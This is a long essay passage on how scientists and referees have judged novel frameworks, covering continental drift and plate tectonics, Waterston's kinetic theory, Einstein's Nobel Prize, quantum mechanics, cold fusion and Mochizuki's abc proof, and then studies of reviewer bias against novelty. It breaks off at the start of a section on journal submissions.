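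Ruse disagrees about uniformitarianism. He thinks Wegener broke the principle, because no force at work today can push a continent through solid rock. Harry Hess of Princeton, who revived the idea of moving continents in 1960, followed it closely. He noted that the ocean floor has only a thin layer of sediment, which would have taken about 260 million years to collect at today's rate, while the earth is about 4.5 billion years old. An expanding earth could have explained this, but Hess rejected that explanation because he knew of nothing that would make the earth expand. Uniformitarianism therefore counted against drift only when geologists took it to mean that the continents had stayed in place, and they could give up that assumption while keeping the principle.

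Oreskes's best evidence for local standards is that Europeans received drift more favourably than Americans did, although both knew the same facts and the same problems with the mechanism. The comparison is imperfect, because Jeffreys, who opposed drift, was British and Daly, who supported it, was American. Familiarity with the rocks of the southern hemisphere also made geologists readier to accept drift. Still, the difference is hard to explain by the geological evidence alone.

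### Rock magnetism and reasonable doubt

Geologists returned to the question in the 1950s because of new measurements of magnetism in rocks. As lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetized in the direction of the earth's magnetic field. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the magnetic poles, and its dip *I* at latitude *λ* is given by tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*. A rock whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees therefore probably formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees.

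P. M. S. Blackett's group in London used such measurements to calculate that India had moved 7,000 km north in the last 80 million years, or nearly 9 cm a year. Keith Runcorn, who led a rival British group, thought at first that the pole had moved rather than the continents. He used European rocks to plot where the north pole seemed to have been at different times, and did the same with North American rocks. If only the pole had moved, the two paths should have coincided. He found that they were a consistent distance apart and that the gap closed if he moved the continents back together across the Atlantic, which led him to support drift.

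Most geologists were not persuaded, and the British geophysicist Dan McKenzie later defended them. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, he argued in 1977 that the conclusions depended on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field, and that the method gives a rock's latitude but not its longitude. He also thought that long chains of reasoning are rarely correct in the earth sciences, because so many things can interfere. To use hypothetical numbers, if an argument has six independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is 53 per cent.

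The measurements had been unreliable too. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley cut hundreds of cubes of rock for his doctorate, and in *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (Morley, 1986) he recalls that tapping one on a table could change the direction of its magnetism by as much as 90 degrees. Researchers later learned to remove this unstable magnetism, but by then many outsiders distrusted research on rock magnetism. By 1964, according to Le Pichon, almost all British scientists at a London meeting on drift accepted it, mainly because of the magnetic evidence, while most of the Americans did not. McKenzie showed that the doubters had respectable reasons, but the people who knew the method best had reached the right answer several years earlier.

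### A prediction that two journals rejected

The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor, which the US Navy paid scientists to explore after the Second World War because it wanted to detect submarines. They found that the mid-ocean ridges form one system about 60,000 km long, with frequent earthquakes and a valley along much of its crest. Hess proposed that hot rock rises at the ridges and becomes new sea floor, which moves away on both sides and sinks back into the earth at deep trenches. Robert Dietz named the process sea-floor spreading. This removed Jeffreys's objection, because continents carried along by the moving sea floor would not have to plough through anything.

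In 1961 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a magnetic map of the floor of the north-eastern Pacific. It showed long parallel stripes where the magnetic field was alternately stronger and weaker than average, which Mason and Raff could not explain. Morley, by then at the Geological Survey of Canada, thought about the stripes for more than a year before he read Dietz's paper. Evidence was growing that the earth's magnetic field had reversed direction many times. If new sea floor forms at a ridge and becomes magnetic as it cools, each reversal should begin a new stripe, and the spreading floor should carry the stripes away from the ridge, preserving a record of the reversals.

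Morley's later memoir, *The Zebra Pattern*, reprints the letter he wrote about this. He estimated that the field reverses about every half a million years, so one strong and one weak stripe together take about a million years to form. On the Pacific map such a pair was about 35 km wide, which meant the sea floor was moving about 3.5 cm a year. He called this a rough figure and thought scientists could better estimate the speed and the time between reversals by dating rocks at widely spaced places and counting the reversals between them.

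*Nature* rejected Morley's letter in the spring of 1963, saying it had no room. He then sent it to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which kept it until late August and rejected it with a referee's note. His two accounts quote the note differently, but in both the referee called the idea interesting and thought it better suited to conversation over drinks. On 7 September, *Nature* published a paper by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge with essentially the same idea.

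Morley blamed the referees' vested interests and narrow training, since few physicists read geology and few geologists understood magnetism. Le Pichon suggests a less damning reason, that the letter contained no new data. Vine and Matthews did have new measurements from the Indian Ocean. A journal can reasonably prefer papers with data, but this preference works against people who explain data that others have already published. Morley lost much of the credit because of the rejections, but they hardly delayed science, because for two years scientists ignored even the version that Vine and Matthews published. Vine later told Morley that its first reception had been poor.

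### Eltanin 19

In 1965 many researchers at the Lamont Geological Observatory near New York, which had the best collection of ocean data in the world, still thought sea-floor spreading was wrong. Le Pichon was one of them. He calculated that if Hess was right, three times as much heat should escape from the sea floor as his colleague Marcus Langseth had measured. The trenches also contained flat, undisturbed sediment, although sinking sea floor should have crumpled it. Le Pichon concluded in his doctoral thesis that Hess's model did not work.

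Le Pichon's calculation and the measurements were both correct. Seawater that circulates through cracks in the young crust carries away much of the heat, which the instruments could not detect. Nobody in the field had thought of this, and the explanation came only after 1969. McKenzie, who already believed in spreading, did the same calculation a year after Le Pichon and made it fit by assuming that the mantle was at 550°C instead of 1,500°C. Le Pichon's figure was much closer to the truth, so his reasoning was better than McKenzie's on this point, but it led him to the wrong conclusion.

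He changed his mind in May 1966, when Walter Pitman showed him a magnetic record that the research ship *Eltanin* had made across a ridge in the South Pacific. The record, known as Eltanin 19, was about 1,000 km long, and the halves on either side of the ridge were almost perfect mirror images. Sea-floor spreading predicts this symmetry. If the floor moves 3.5 cm a year on each side, for example, a reversal one million years ago should leave the edge of a stripe 35 km from the ridge in both directions.

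The stripes also had the right widths. Researchers had dated the reversals from lavas on land and found the same sequence in sediment cores from the sea bed. The pattern in the *Eltanin* record matched both, including a brief reversal that other scientists had just discovered. The philosopher Henry Frankel later argued that this threefold agreement ended the controversy, because people who believed in fixed continents could not explain it.

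Neil Opdyke, who worked on the sediment cores, recalled that his colleague James Heirtzler at first called the record too perfect and blamed electrical currents in the mantle. But opposition collapsed quickly after Pitman presented the record in Washington in April. That November Lynn Sykes reported a test of another prediction, which Wilson had made in 1965. Many ridges are broken into offset segments. If new sea floor moves away from each segment, the rock along the break between them must slip in the opposite direction to the one the offset suggests. Sykes used earthquake records to show that it does. At a conference in New York the same month, the chairman could not find a scientist willing to defend fixed continents.

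In 1967 and 1968 McKenzie and Robert Parker, Jason Morgan, and Le Pichon worked out how rigid plates move on a sphere. They used Leonhard Euler's theorem that any such movement is a rotation about some axis. Le Pichon stresses that the community accepted plate tectonics before anyone had fully demonstrated it. Drilling between 1968 and 1975 confirmed the predicted ages of the sea floor, and satellites did not measure the speeds of the plates until the 1980s.

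### Whether this was a revolution in Kuhn's sense

Many of the geologists involved thought they had lived through one of Kuhn's revolutions. Ruse quotes Wilson and Allan Cox, who took part, and Anthony Hallam and Ursula Marvin, who wrote its history. Tanya Atwater, then a young geophysicist in California, described hearing about plates from McKenzie and Parker over beer. She wrote that when scattered facts suddenly fell into order, it was "like an explosion inside".

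But *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* notes that none of these four authors mentioned incommensurability, and that they mostly took for granted that the new theory was better. They borrowed Kuhn's account of how a revolution feels and how quickly it spreads, but not his claim that the two sides lack a common measure.

Ruse agrees with them about the psychology but finds little change in methods. Before and after the 1960s, geologists valued theories that use one hypothesis to explain facts in many fields. They agreed about what an earthquake or a mountain range was, so they could understand each other. In his view, they changed their minds mainly because an enormous amount of new information arrived between about 1955 and 1965. David Kitts, a geologist and philosopher, also thought that methods had changed little, because geologists took their basic theory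 from physics and did not revise it to fit geological evidence. Rachel Laudan objected that Thomas Chamberlin had once attacked a whole cosmology to defend his geology.

*The Non-Kuhnian Nature of the Recent Revolution in the Earth Sciences* (Frankel, 1978) rejected Kuhn's model for a different reason. Kuhn described one ruling paradigm replacing another, but geologists in the 1920s were already choosing among several rival theories, including those of a contracting earth and permanent continents.

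Oreskes's earlier explanation also made the rejection look more reasonable. In 1988 she argued that the evidence of the 1920s was of a weaker kind than that of the 1960s. The evidence for plate tectonics consisted of instrument readings and calculations, while Wegener relied on similarities between rocks, fossils and coastlines. How similar two things look depends partly on who is looking. For example, to judge how well Africa and South America fit together, geologists had to decide whether a continent ends at the shore or at the edge of its underwater shelf. Ruse suspected that some of them chose whichever boundary fitted best.

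Her two explanations are compatible, because a preference for measurements over resemblances is itself a standard, and Americans held it strongly. The standard was not foolish, but most of the resemblances that Wegener and du Toit described turned out to be real, so it led geologists to discard much good evidence instead of giving it little weight.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts that evidence alone ended the controversy. He describes a contest between two long-lived styles of thought, one treating the earth as fixed and the other as mobile, and traces the idea of separated continents back to the geographer Abraham Ortelius in 1596. This history makes it harder to claim that Wegener's idea failed because it was too new. But styles of thought do not explain why Le Pichon, who had worked at Lamont with the believers in a fixed earth, changed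 his mind when he saw a magnetic record.

### Did geologists agree because the theory met every standard?

Rachel and Larry Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method*, used this case to explain how scientists with different standards can come to agree. They thought that some geologists accept a theory once it explains many known facts, while others wait until it makes a successful novel prediction, the test that Lakatos had emphasised. Drift satisfied the less demanding geologists in the 1920s, and they kept working on it. The rest joined them in 1966, when the evidence from magnetic stripes and Sykes's earthquake studies met the strictest standard. The theory then had dominance, meaning that it satisfied every standard in use, so geologists could agree on it whichever standard they preferred.

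Kaiser (1993), in *Philosophers Adrift?*, replied that the history does not fit the model and may even weaken it. He argued that geologists could disagree about drift while sharing the same methods, because they interpreted observations in light of theories they already held. They also worked in separate specialities and often could not assess each other's results. In his view, they came to agree because theories developed and measurements became far more precise, which made differences of interpretation matter much less.

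Le Pichon's conversion supports part of Kaiser's objection. In May 1966 he still could not explain the heat measurements or the flat sediment in the trenches, and a rival model of convection, favoured by Lamont's director Maurice Ewing, fitted the heat measurements better. Spreading was not better on every point when he accepted it. He decided that the magnetic evidence outweighed the problems and that someone would solve them later. This is closer to the weighing Kuhn described than to dominance. The Laudans could answer that dominance only requires a theory to meet each standard overall, not to fit every fact better than its rivals. But someone still has to judge whether a theory with known errors meets the standard of accuracy.

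The successful prediction also fit more than one theory. A few scientists believed that the earth was expanding, which would also create new sea floor at the ridges and symmetrical stripes on either side. The historian Homer LeGrand thought they lost partly because they were few, had little authority and were inactive in the crucial years. Ewing also raised a serious physical objection to their theory, that the earth's radius would have had to grow by 75 per cent in a hundred million years. In the later 1960s seismologists at Lamont showed that old sea floor sinks at the trenches, so the earth does not need to expand to make room for new sea floor.

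### Where the fifty-four years went

The *Eltanin* record came 54 years after Wegener's first lectures, but the scientists who judged his theory were not to blame for all of that delay. Nobody could have tested the 1963 prediction in the 1930s, because scientists made the magnetic maps with an instrument developed to find submarines in the Second World War. Once the test existed, it took three years to confirm the prediction and about seven more months for public opposition to disappear. Le Pichon doubts that science would have advanced any faster if everyone had accepted Hess's idea in 1960.

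The earlier decades are harder to excuse. In 1930 a careful geologist could reasonably have said that Wegener's mechanism was impossible, that Holmes's was untested and that the evidence for some former connection between the continents was strong. On that view, drift was an unproven theory worth working on. Many American geologists instead called it unscientific because it did not look like good geology to them. They were much less demanding when Schuchert and Willis proposed their land bridges. They finally judged drift well by checking its accuracy against a measurement that believers and sceptics could both read.

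Sceptics also did much of the work that proved the theory. Ewing never accepted plate tectonics, and shortly before his death in 1974 he told Le Pichon that he still hoped each returning ship would bring evidence against it. But he had kept two ships at sea permanently, recording everything their instruments could measure, and he let his younger colleagues argue about what the data meant.

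## Other case histories, including new frameworks rightly rejected

Geologists could return to continental drift in the 1950s because Wegener's evidence had stayed in print. By contrast, John James Waterston, a Scottish engineer who taught naval cadets in Bombay, submitted the only copy of his best work, and the judges who rejected it kept the manuscript.

### Waterston's theory of gases

In December 1845 Waterston submitted a paper to the Royal Society of London that treated a gas as tiny elastic particles in constant motion. On this view a gas exerts pressure because its particles strike the walls of the container. If they move twice as fast, each one hits the wall twice as often and twice as hard, so the pressure quadruples. Waterston also worked out that in a mixture of gases the mean square speed of the molecules is inversely proportional to their weight. An oxygen molecule is 16 times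 as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, so it typically moves a quarter as fast. In *Waterston, John James* (Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008), the historian Stephen Brush credits him with the first statement of this law.

Two Fellows of the Society refereed the paper. Baden Powell, professor of geometry at Oxford, acknowledged the author's mathematical skill but found the basic principle "very difficult to admit". The astronomer John Lubbock called the paper "nothing but nonsense, unfit even for reading before the Society". The Society had already read it at a meeting on 5 March 1846, two months before the date on *Referee's report by John William Lubbock*.

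Both men objected to the starting assumption, and historians differ on how far that excuses them. Bushell (2023), in *Every cloud*, points out that many scientists did not yet believe in atoms. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography calls the verdicts harsh even for the time, because a substantial part of the scientific community already accepted that heat and mechanical energy are related. The Society also had some reason for caution. *Neglected Pioneers* describes another theory of moving particles, which John Herapath had submitted in 1820. Herapath found the right relation between pressure, volume and speed, but took temperature to be proportional to a particle's momentum instead of its energy. His theory therefore predicted the wrong temperature for a mixture of hot and cold fluids, which was easy to check with a thermometer.

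Waterston asked for his manuscript back to publish it elsewhere. The Society refused, though Bushell found that it offered to have a copy made at Waterston's expense. Waterston circulated a twelve-page summary and mentioned the theory in later papers, with little effect. Other physicists revived the idea in the 1850s, and Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell made it respectable. In 1891 Lord Rayleigh, by then the Society's secretary, followed up a reference in one of Waterston's papers on sound, found the manuscript in the archive and published it. Waterston had died eight years earlier. Rayleigh thought that printing the paper in 1845 would have advanced the subject by ten or fifteen years.

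Rayleigh nevertheless defended the referees, and advised ambitious young authors to establish themselves first with work "whose scope is limited, and whose value is easily judged". The advice was shrewd, since the British Association had rejected one of Rayleigh's own papers when his name was missing from it. But the Society could have published work it doubted. Twenty years after Waterston's rejection, William Thomson, in *Referee's report by William Thomson, 1st Baron Kelvin*, recommended printing Maxwell's paper on the same theory although he thought its conclusion wrong, and suggested that Maxwell warn the readers. Maxwell was famous by then, so the comparison is not a fair test of the referees, but it does illustrate a way to handle a doubtful framework that the Society could easily have used in 1846.

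### Relativity and the Nobel committee

Einstein was already the most celebrated physicist in the world when the five Swedes on the Nobel physics committee turned down relativity. In *Einstein and the Nobel Committee*, the historian Robert Marc Friedman (2005) describes most of them as experimentalists who regarded precise measurement as the highest goal of physics. In 1920 the committee passed over Einstein and gave the prize to Charles-Edouard Guillaume, who had discovered a nickel-steel alloy that hardly expands when heated.

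The chemist Svante Arrhenius wrote the committee's report on relativity that year. He acknowledged that the theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, but noted that astronomers had failed to find the reddening of sunlight it predicted, which was a fair objection in 1920. He also dismissed the eclipse measurements of 1919, arguing that the possible error was larger than the effect. That claim is hard to reconcile with the published figures. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars at its edge by 1.75 seconds of arc. The two sets of photographs the astronomers relied on gave 1.98, with a probable error of 0.12, and 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. A sceptic could reasonably have asked about a third, blurred set, which gave about 0.9 and which the astronomers had discounted.

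*The dramatic story behind general relativity's Nobel Prize snub* (Advanced Science News, 2022) reports that Friedman concluded the committee was biased as well as confused. Arrhenius repeated a German critic's claim that an older theory already explained Mercury's orbit, but did not mention that Max von Laue had found serious errors in that theory. Some of Arrhenius's other sources were newspaper articles by antisemitic opponents of Einstein.

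Allvar Gullstrand, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the optics of the eye, wrote a fifty-page report on relativity in 1921. *The incredibly strange story of Einstein's Nobel prize* (2021) quotes his view that its effects were "so small that in general they lie below the limits of experimental error". He also argued that even a confirmed bending of starlight would not support Einstein, because classical physics might explain it too. The theoretical physicist Carl Wilhelm Oseen repeatedly pointed out his misunderstandings, but Gullstrand kept raising new objections. The Academy followed Gullstrand's advice and awarded no physics prize that year. In 1922 Gullstrand rejected a suggestion to consult a foreign expert.

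Gullstrand and Einstein's supporters shared accuracy as a standard, and it could have settled the matter. Gullstrand prevented this by ruling out in advance the results that could have counted against him. Most of his colleagues could not follow the mathematics, and Friedman thinks they deferred to his standing in the Academy.

Oseen found a way to give Einstein the prize without changing anyone's mind about relativity. Einstein had also proposed a law for the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Under this law, an electron's maximum energy is *hf* − *W*, where *h* is Planck's constant, *f* is the frequency of the light and *W* is the energy the electron needs to escape the metal. Einstein derived it from the idea that light comes in particles, which few physicists believed. Robert Millikan did not believe it either, but he had confirmed the law in 1916. Oseen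 proposed a prize for the law alone, as a discovery that a "measuring physicist" would admire, and the committee agreed. The Academy awarded Einstein the postponed 1921 prize in November 1922 and insisted that the diploma not mention relativity.

Gullstrand's mistake did little harm to physics, because he controlled only a prize and physicists elsewhere went on using and testing relativity. Waterston's referees could do more harm because they decided whether his paper was published.

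### Quantum mechanics, 1925 to 1927

Physicists accepted quantum mechanics within about two years, although it departed further from common sense than relativity did. It replaced Niels Bohr's 1913 theory, in which electrons circled the nucleus in certain permitted orbits. Bohr's theory worked well for hydrogen but not for helium, the next simplest atom. Experiments showed that removing one of helium's electrons took nearly 25 electronvolts, but calculations from the theory gave roughly 21. Bohr's circle knew the theory was failing. Kuhn, who used the episode as an example of a crisis, quotes a letter in which Wolfgang Pauli wished he had become a film comedian and never heard of physics.

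In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up orbits, which nobody could observe, and described an atom by tables of numbers for its possible jumps between energy levels. When these tables are multiplied, *a* times *b* need not equal *b* times *a*. Early in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published a theory that looked entirely different, treating the electron as a wave. Each man intensely disliked the other's approach, but both theories gave the energy levels of hydrogen as −13.6/*n*² electronvolts, where *n* is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electron that drops from the third level to the second therefore gives out 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.89 electronvolts, the energy of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Schrödinger and others soon argued that the two theories were mathematically equivalent, so a physicist who found Heisenberg's tables baffling could do the same calculation with the familiar mathematics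 of waves.

Several things made agreement easier than in geology. Physicists already had thousands of precisely measured spectral lines, which everyone accepted as the test. The leading experts on the old theory had taught or worked with the physicists who developed the new one, and did not want to defend a theory they no longer believed. Bohr had also long required that quantum calculations approach the classical results for large orbits, which linked the new theory to familiar physics. By 1929 Egil Hylleraas had used the new theory to calculate helium's missing figure almost exactly.

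Above all, physicists could use the theory without agreeing on what it meant. Schrödinger hoped that his waves were real, while Max Born interpreted them as giving the probabilities of measurement results. Einstein thought the theory incomplete for the rest of his life, but he nominated Heisenberg and Schrödinger for the Nobel Prize. In 1927 Louis de Broglie proposed that particles have definite positions and that a wave guides them. Most physicists dismissed the idea, but in 1952 David Bohm showed that it could reproduce the standard theory's predictions. In *Quantum Mechanics: Historical Contingency and the Copenhagen Hegemony* (1994), the philosopher James Cushing argued that physicists might have adopted de Broglie's view if events had happened in a different order. The spectral lines settled which equations to use but not how to interpret them, and physicists still disagree about the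 interpretation.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. One electrode was a rod of palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They reported that some cells gave off more heat than they could explain chemically, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the palladium.

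Physicists could check this quickly. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they almost always produce either a neutron and a light form of helium or a proton and a heavier form of hydrogen, in about equal proportions. Each fusion releases an average of about 3.65 million electronvolts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. These should release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone working beside the cell. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons a second.

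They replied that most of the heat came from some unknown nuclear process. A defender could say that the physicists were judging a new phenomenon by the old paradigm's account of fusion, much as Newton's critics demanded a mechanical cause for gravity. That defence would have been somewhat persuasive if neutrons had been the only evidence against the claim.

But the claim also failed by the standard its proponents had chosen, the measurement of heat. This measurement is harder than it sounds. Suppose a cell runs at 5 volts and half an amp, and so takes in 2.5 watts. Splitting the water uses about 0.75 watts, which the escaping gases carry away, so 1.75 watts should appear as heat. If some of the gas recombines inside the cell, the cell gives off more heat than that and seems to produce extra energy. Recombination could not account for heat above 2.5 watts, so other laboratories had to repeat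 the experiment.

At the California Institute of Technology, the chemist Nathan Lewis and a team that included nuclear physicists tried many versions of the palladium and the solution but found no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. Britain's Harwell laboratory, which had advice from Fleischmann, also found nothing. Richard Petrasso and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the gamma-ray peak Fleischmann and Pons had published was the wrong shape to come from neutrons. Physicists at Utah put detectors beside the cells in Pons's laboratory and recorded no sign of fusion. In November 1989 a panel of the US Department of Energy advised against a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments.

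Supporters argued that the failed attempts had used the wrong palladium or had not run long enough. This was a reasonable reply at first, since materials do vary, but it became less convincing as failures accumulated and nobody could specify a recipe that worked reliably for other labs. The philosopher Huw Price complained in 2015 that cold fusion had become a "reputation trap", in which scientists who look at the evidence lose their colleagues' respect. He had a point about the incentives. But between 2015 and 2019, Google paid about 30 researchers with modern equipment and no stake in the old dispute to look again. They reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect.

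### Mochizuki's proof and the demand to learn a new language

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four long papers on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. He said they proved the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers *a* + *b* = *c* with no common factor. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. Usually *d* is larger than *c*, but in 3 + 125 = 128, for example, *d* is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 and *c* is about *d* to the power 1.43. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have a *c* larger than *d* raised to that power.

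Hardly anyone could read the papers, which used a large vocabulary Mochizuki had developed over many years. Within three months the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that the author's job is to convince others, who have no duty to learn a theory to find out whether it works. Mochizuki thought critics had to study the papers in detail first. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes the resulting deadlock quite fairly: mathematicians won't spend years studying the theory without some confidence that it is correct, and he believes they can't properly follow its logic without that study.

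Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix did study it, and spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing it with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They reported that the proof broke down at one step, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Much simplified, the strategy is to take a quantity *h* that measures the size of a problem and show that, for a large number *N*, *Nh* exceeds *h* by at most a fixed amount *C*. Then *h* is at most *C*/(*N* − 1). The theory makes the comparison through several separate copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that matching up the copies consistently requires rescaling by a factor so large that it cancels the advantage of *N*, leaving no useful limit on *h*.

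Mochizuki answered that Scholze and Stix had merged copies that the theory must keep apart. His *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory* attributes the criticism to "fundamental misunderstandings" and points out that the papers were refereed for seven and a half years. The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal of his own institute, of which he was chief editor, though he took no part in handling them. Joshi's *Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12 and my quest for its proof* (2023) disputes the objections of Scholze and Stix but offers a different route to the result, one that neither they nor Mochizuki accept.

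Experiments can't help here as they did with cold fusion. Many number theorists expect the abc conjecture to be true, and a faulty proof can have a true conclusion, so checking more sums would not show whether Mochizuki's argument is sound. Both sides have turned to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. He led a project to check his own 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, by computer because referees had spent years on it and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct.

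A group called Project LANA began preparing to do the same for Mochizuki's theory in 2023. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026), its five core members include Hoshi, and also Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led a project to check a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean. They first have to understand the theory well enough to remove every ambiguity themselves, because no program can do this by mechanical conversion.

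In July 2026 the group published an interim report, summarised in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In particular, the papers do not clearly explain why two calculations are, in Mochizuki's phrase, "tautologically equivalent". The group suspended judgement on whether this is a gap in the proof or in its own understanding. In *Various and Sundry*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) concluded that the journal had published a proof with a gap, at the place Scholze and Stix had identified eight years earlier, though he described this as a non-expert's opinion.

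According to passages quoted in a reader's comment under Woit's post, the LANA group agrees that the comparison Scholze and Stix described fails and that repairing it would ruin the proof. But the group thinks Mochizuki's intended argument makes a different comparison, which it does not consider obviously wrong but cannot prove.

Mochizuki's group has its own Lean project. In April 2026 Mochizuki wrote that the group had produced skeleton code for the last part of the disputed step, but that the code was not yet detailed enough to release. He presented Lean mainly as a way to communicate a logic he considers simple. Skeleton code can help with that, but Lean only checks that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. If the disputed equivalence is one of them, a successful check does not settle the dispute.

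"You have not learned the framework" is sometimes a fair reply. Oseen was right to say it to Gullstrand, because he could point to particular errors in Gullstrand's reasoning that other physicists could confirm. If the LANA group is right, Mochizuki also had a fair complaint about the argument that Scholze and Stix attributed to him. The reply becomes a way to avoid criticism when its author counts every failure to be convinced as a failure to learn. By 2026 capable mathematicians had worked on the theory for over a year, with Mochizuki's colleague on the team and in continuing contact with him, and many of them still could not follow the one step that critics had named in 2018. They are right to withhold judgment, and most number theorists are right not to treat the abc conjecture as proved in the meantime. Mochizuki now has to supply the missing explanation, since nobody else can.

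### Why remembered cases mislead

Waterston's story is famous because his theory was later accepted. Rayleigh recognised the manuscript's importance only because Clausius and Maxwell had since made its ideas standard, and nobody searches archives for rejected papers that were wrong. A collection of such stories therefore makes judges look worse than they are. The record could also be biased in their favour, since some correct work may have disappeared so completely that nobody knows a referee rejected it. Adding cold fusion restores some balance, but a few cases picked for contrast cannot show how often judges err in either direction.

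Philosophers of science have had the same problem, because they usually supported their theories with examples that fitted. In *Scrutinizing Science* (1988), Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan set out to test such theories. With several colleagues, they had extracted specific claims from the writings of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and Larry Laudan and restated them in a common vocabulary, with "guiding assumptions" standing for both Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's hard cores, so that one case could count for or against several authors. Historians and philosophers then compared selected claims with sixteen episodes, from Galileo's support for Copernicus to plate tectonics. At least two episodes concerned theories that were rejected: Descartes's theory that whirlpools of matter carry the planets, and the theory of an expanding earth.

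Lakatos's emphasis on novel predictions did badly, because in several of the episodes scientists accepted a framework mainly for solving known problems, without waiting for it to predict anything new. Kuhn's picture of paradigms that change abruptly and as a whole also did badly. Carleton Perrin's chapter on the chemical revolution, for example, described chemists who adopted Lavoisier's system gradually, accepting some parts before others. This supports Larry Laudan's view that the parts of a paradigm can change separately, and it weakens the argument that someone judging a new framework must accept it whole or not at all.

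The results deserve some caution, since Laudan was both an editor and one of the theorists under test. The contributors generally wrote about episodes they already knew well, so the sixteen were not a random sample. The common vocabulary also made incommensurability difficult to test, because anyone using it had to assume that rival frameworks can be restated in neutral terms without losing anything important. One good counterexample can refute a claim that scientists always behave in a certain way, but sixteen cases are weak evidence of how often they do. To estimate how often referees reject correct work, someone would have to choose the papers without knowing which ones turned out to be right. The Royal Society's archive would allow this for one journal, since it holds referees' reports from 1832 to 1954, on forgotten papers as well as famous ones.

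## Statistical and experimental studies of how experts judge novel work

In most statistical studies of expert judgement, researchers either calculate how unusual a piece of work is and look at how judges treated it, or count how often other scientists later cited it. They don't try to establish which work was right, because that can take decades. Both methods cover far more cases than a historian can, including forgotten ones.

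### A grant competition with randomly assigned judges

Funders normally choose reviewers who know the topic, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects the proposal or the choice of reviewer. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition, for research on hormone-related disease, attracted 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The reviewers were 142 researchers at the school. Some had published on the disease, some had only written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. Each reviewer rated the likely impact of 15 proposals from 1 to 10, without seeing the authors' names.

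A librarian labelled each proposal with about a dozen subject headings from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. The researchers measured how close a judge was to a proposal's topic by comparing these headings with those on the judge's own publications. Closer judges gave lower scores. The gap between the closest and most distant judges was about one point, which is large when scores typically varied by 2.6 points around their average. Because proposals were assigned to judges at random, closeness to the topic must have caused the difference.

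Boudreau and colleagues think specialists are harsher because they notice more faults. They found little sign of self-interest. Judges who wanted to hold back competitors should have been especially hard on the proposals closest to their own work, but scores changed smoothly with distance from that work. The economist Danielle Li found the opposite pattern at the US National Institutes of Health, where proposals that cited members of the deciding committee were more likely to win. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, so her result may reflect acquaintance more than expertise.

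The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the percentage of its pairs of subject headings that had never appeared together on any paper in PubMed, the main database of medical research. A proposal with 12 headings has 66 pairs, so if 6 of them were new, its novelty was about 9 per cent. The researchers ranked the proposals by this percentage. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features such as length, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for nearly all of this difference. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

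This second finding is less secure than the first. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, those for applicants from the school's own university. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may also have been worse. Boudreau and colleagues reply that if novel proposals were riskier, judges should have disagreed about them more, and they did not. That reply is weak, since judges can easily agree that a proposal is unlikely to succeed.

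The study cites Kuhn and also bears on his account of paradigms. If training in a paradigm makes people reject departures from it, specialists should have penalised novel proposals more than outsiders did. The researchers looked for this pattern and found no significant evidence of it. However, the outsiders were also medical researchers at the same institution, so they may have shared most of the specialists' standards.

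### Papers that already have results

Journals seem to treat novelty better than funders do. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed confidential records of about 27,000 submissions, including many rejected ones, from the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences.

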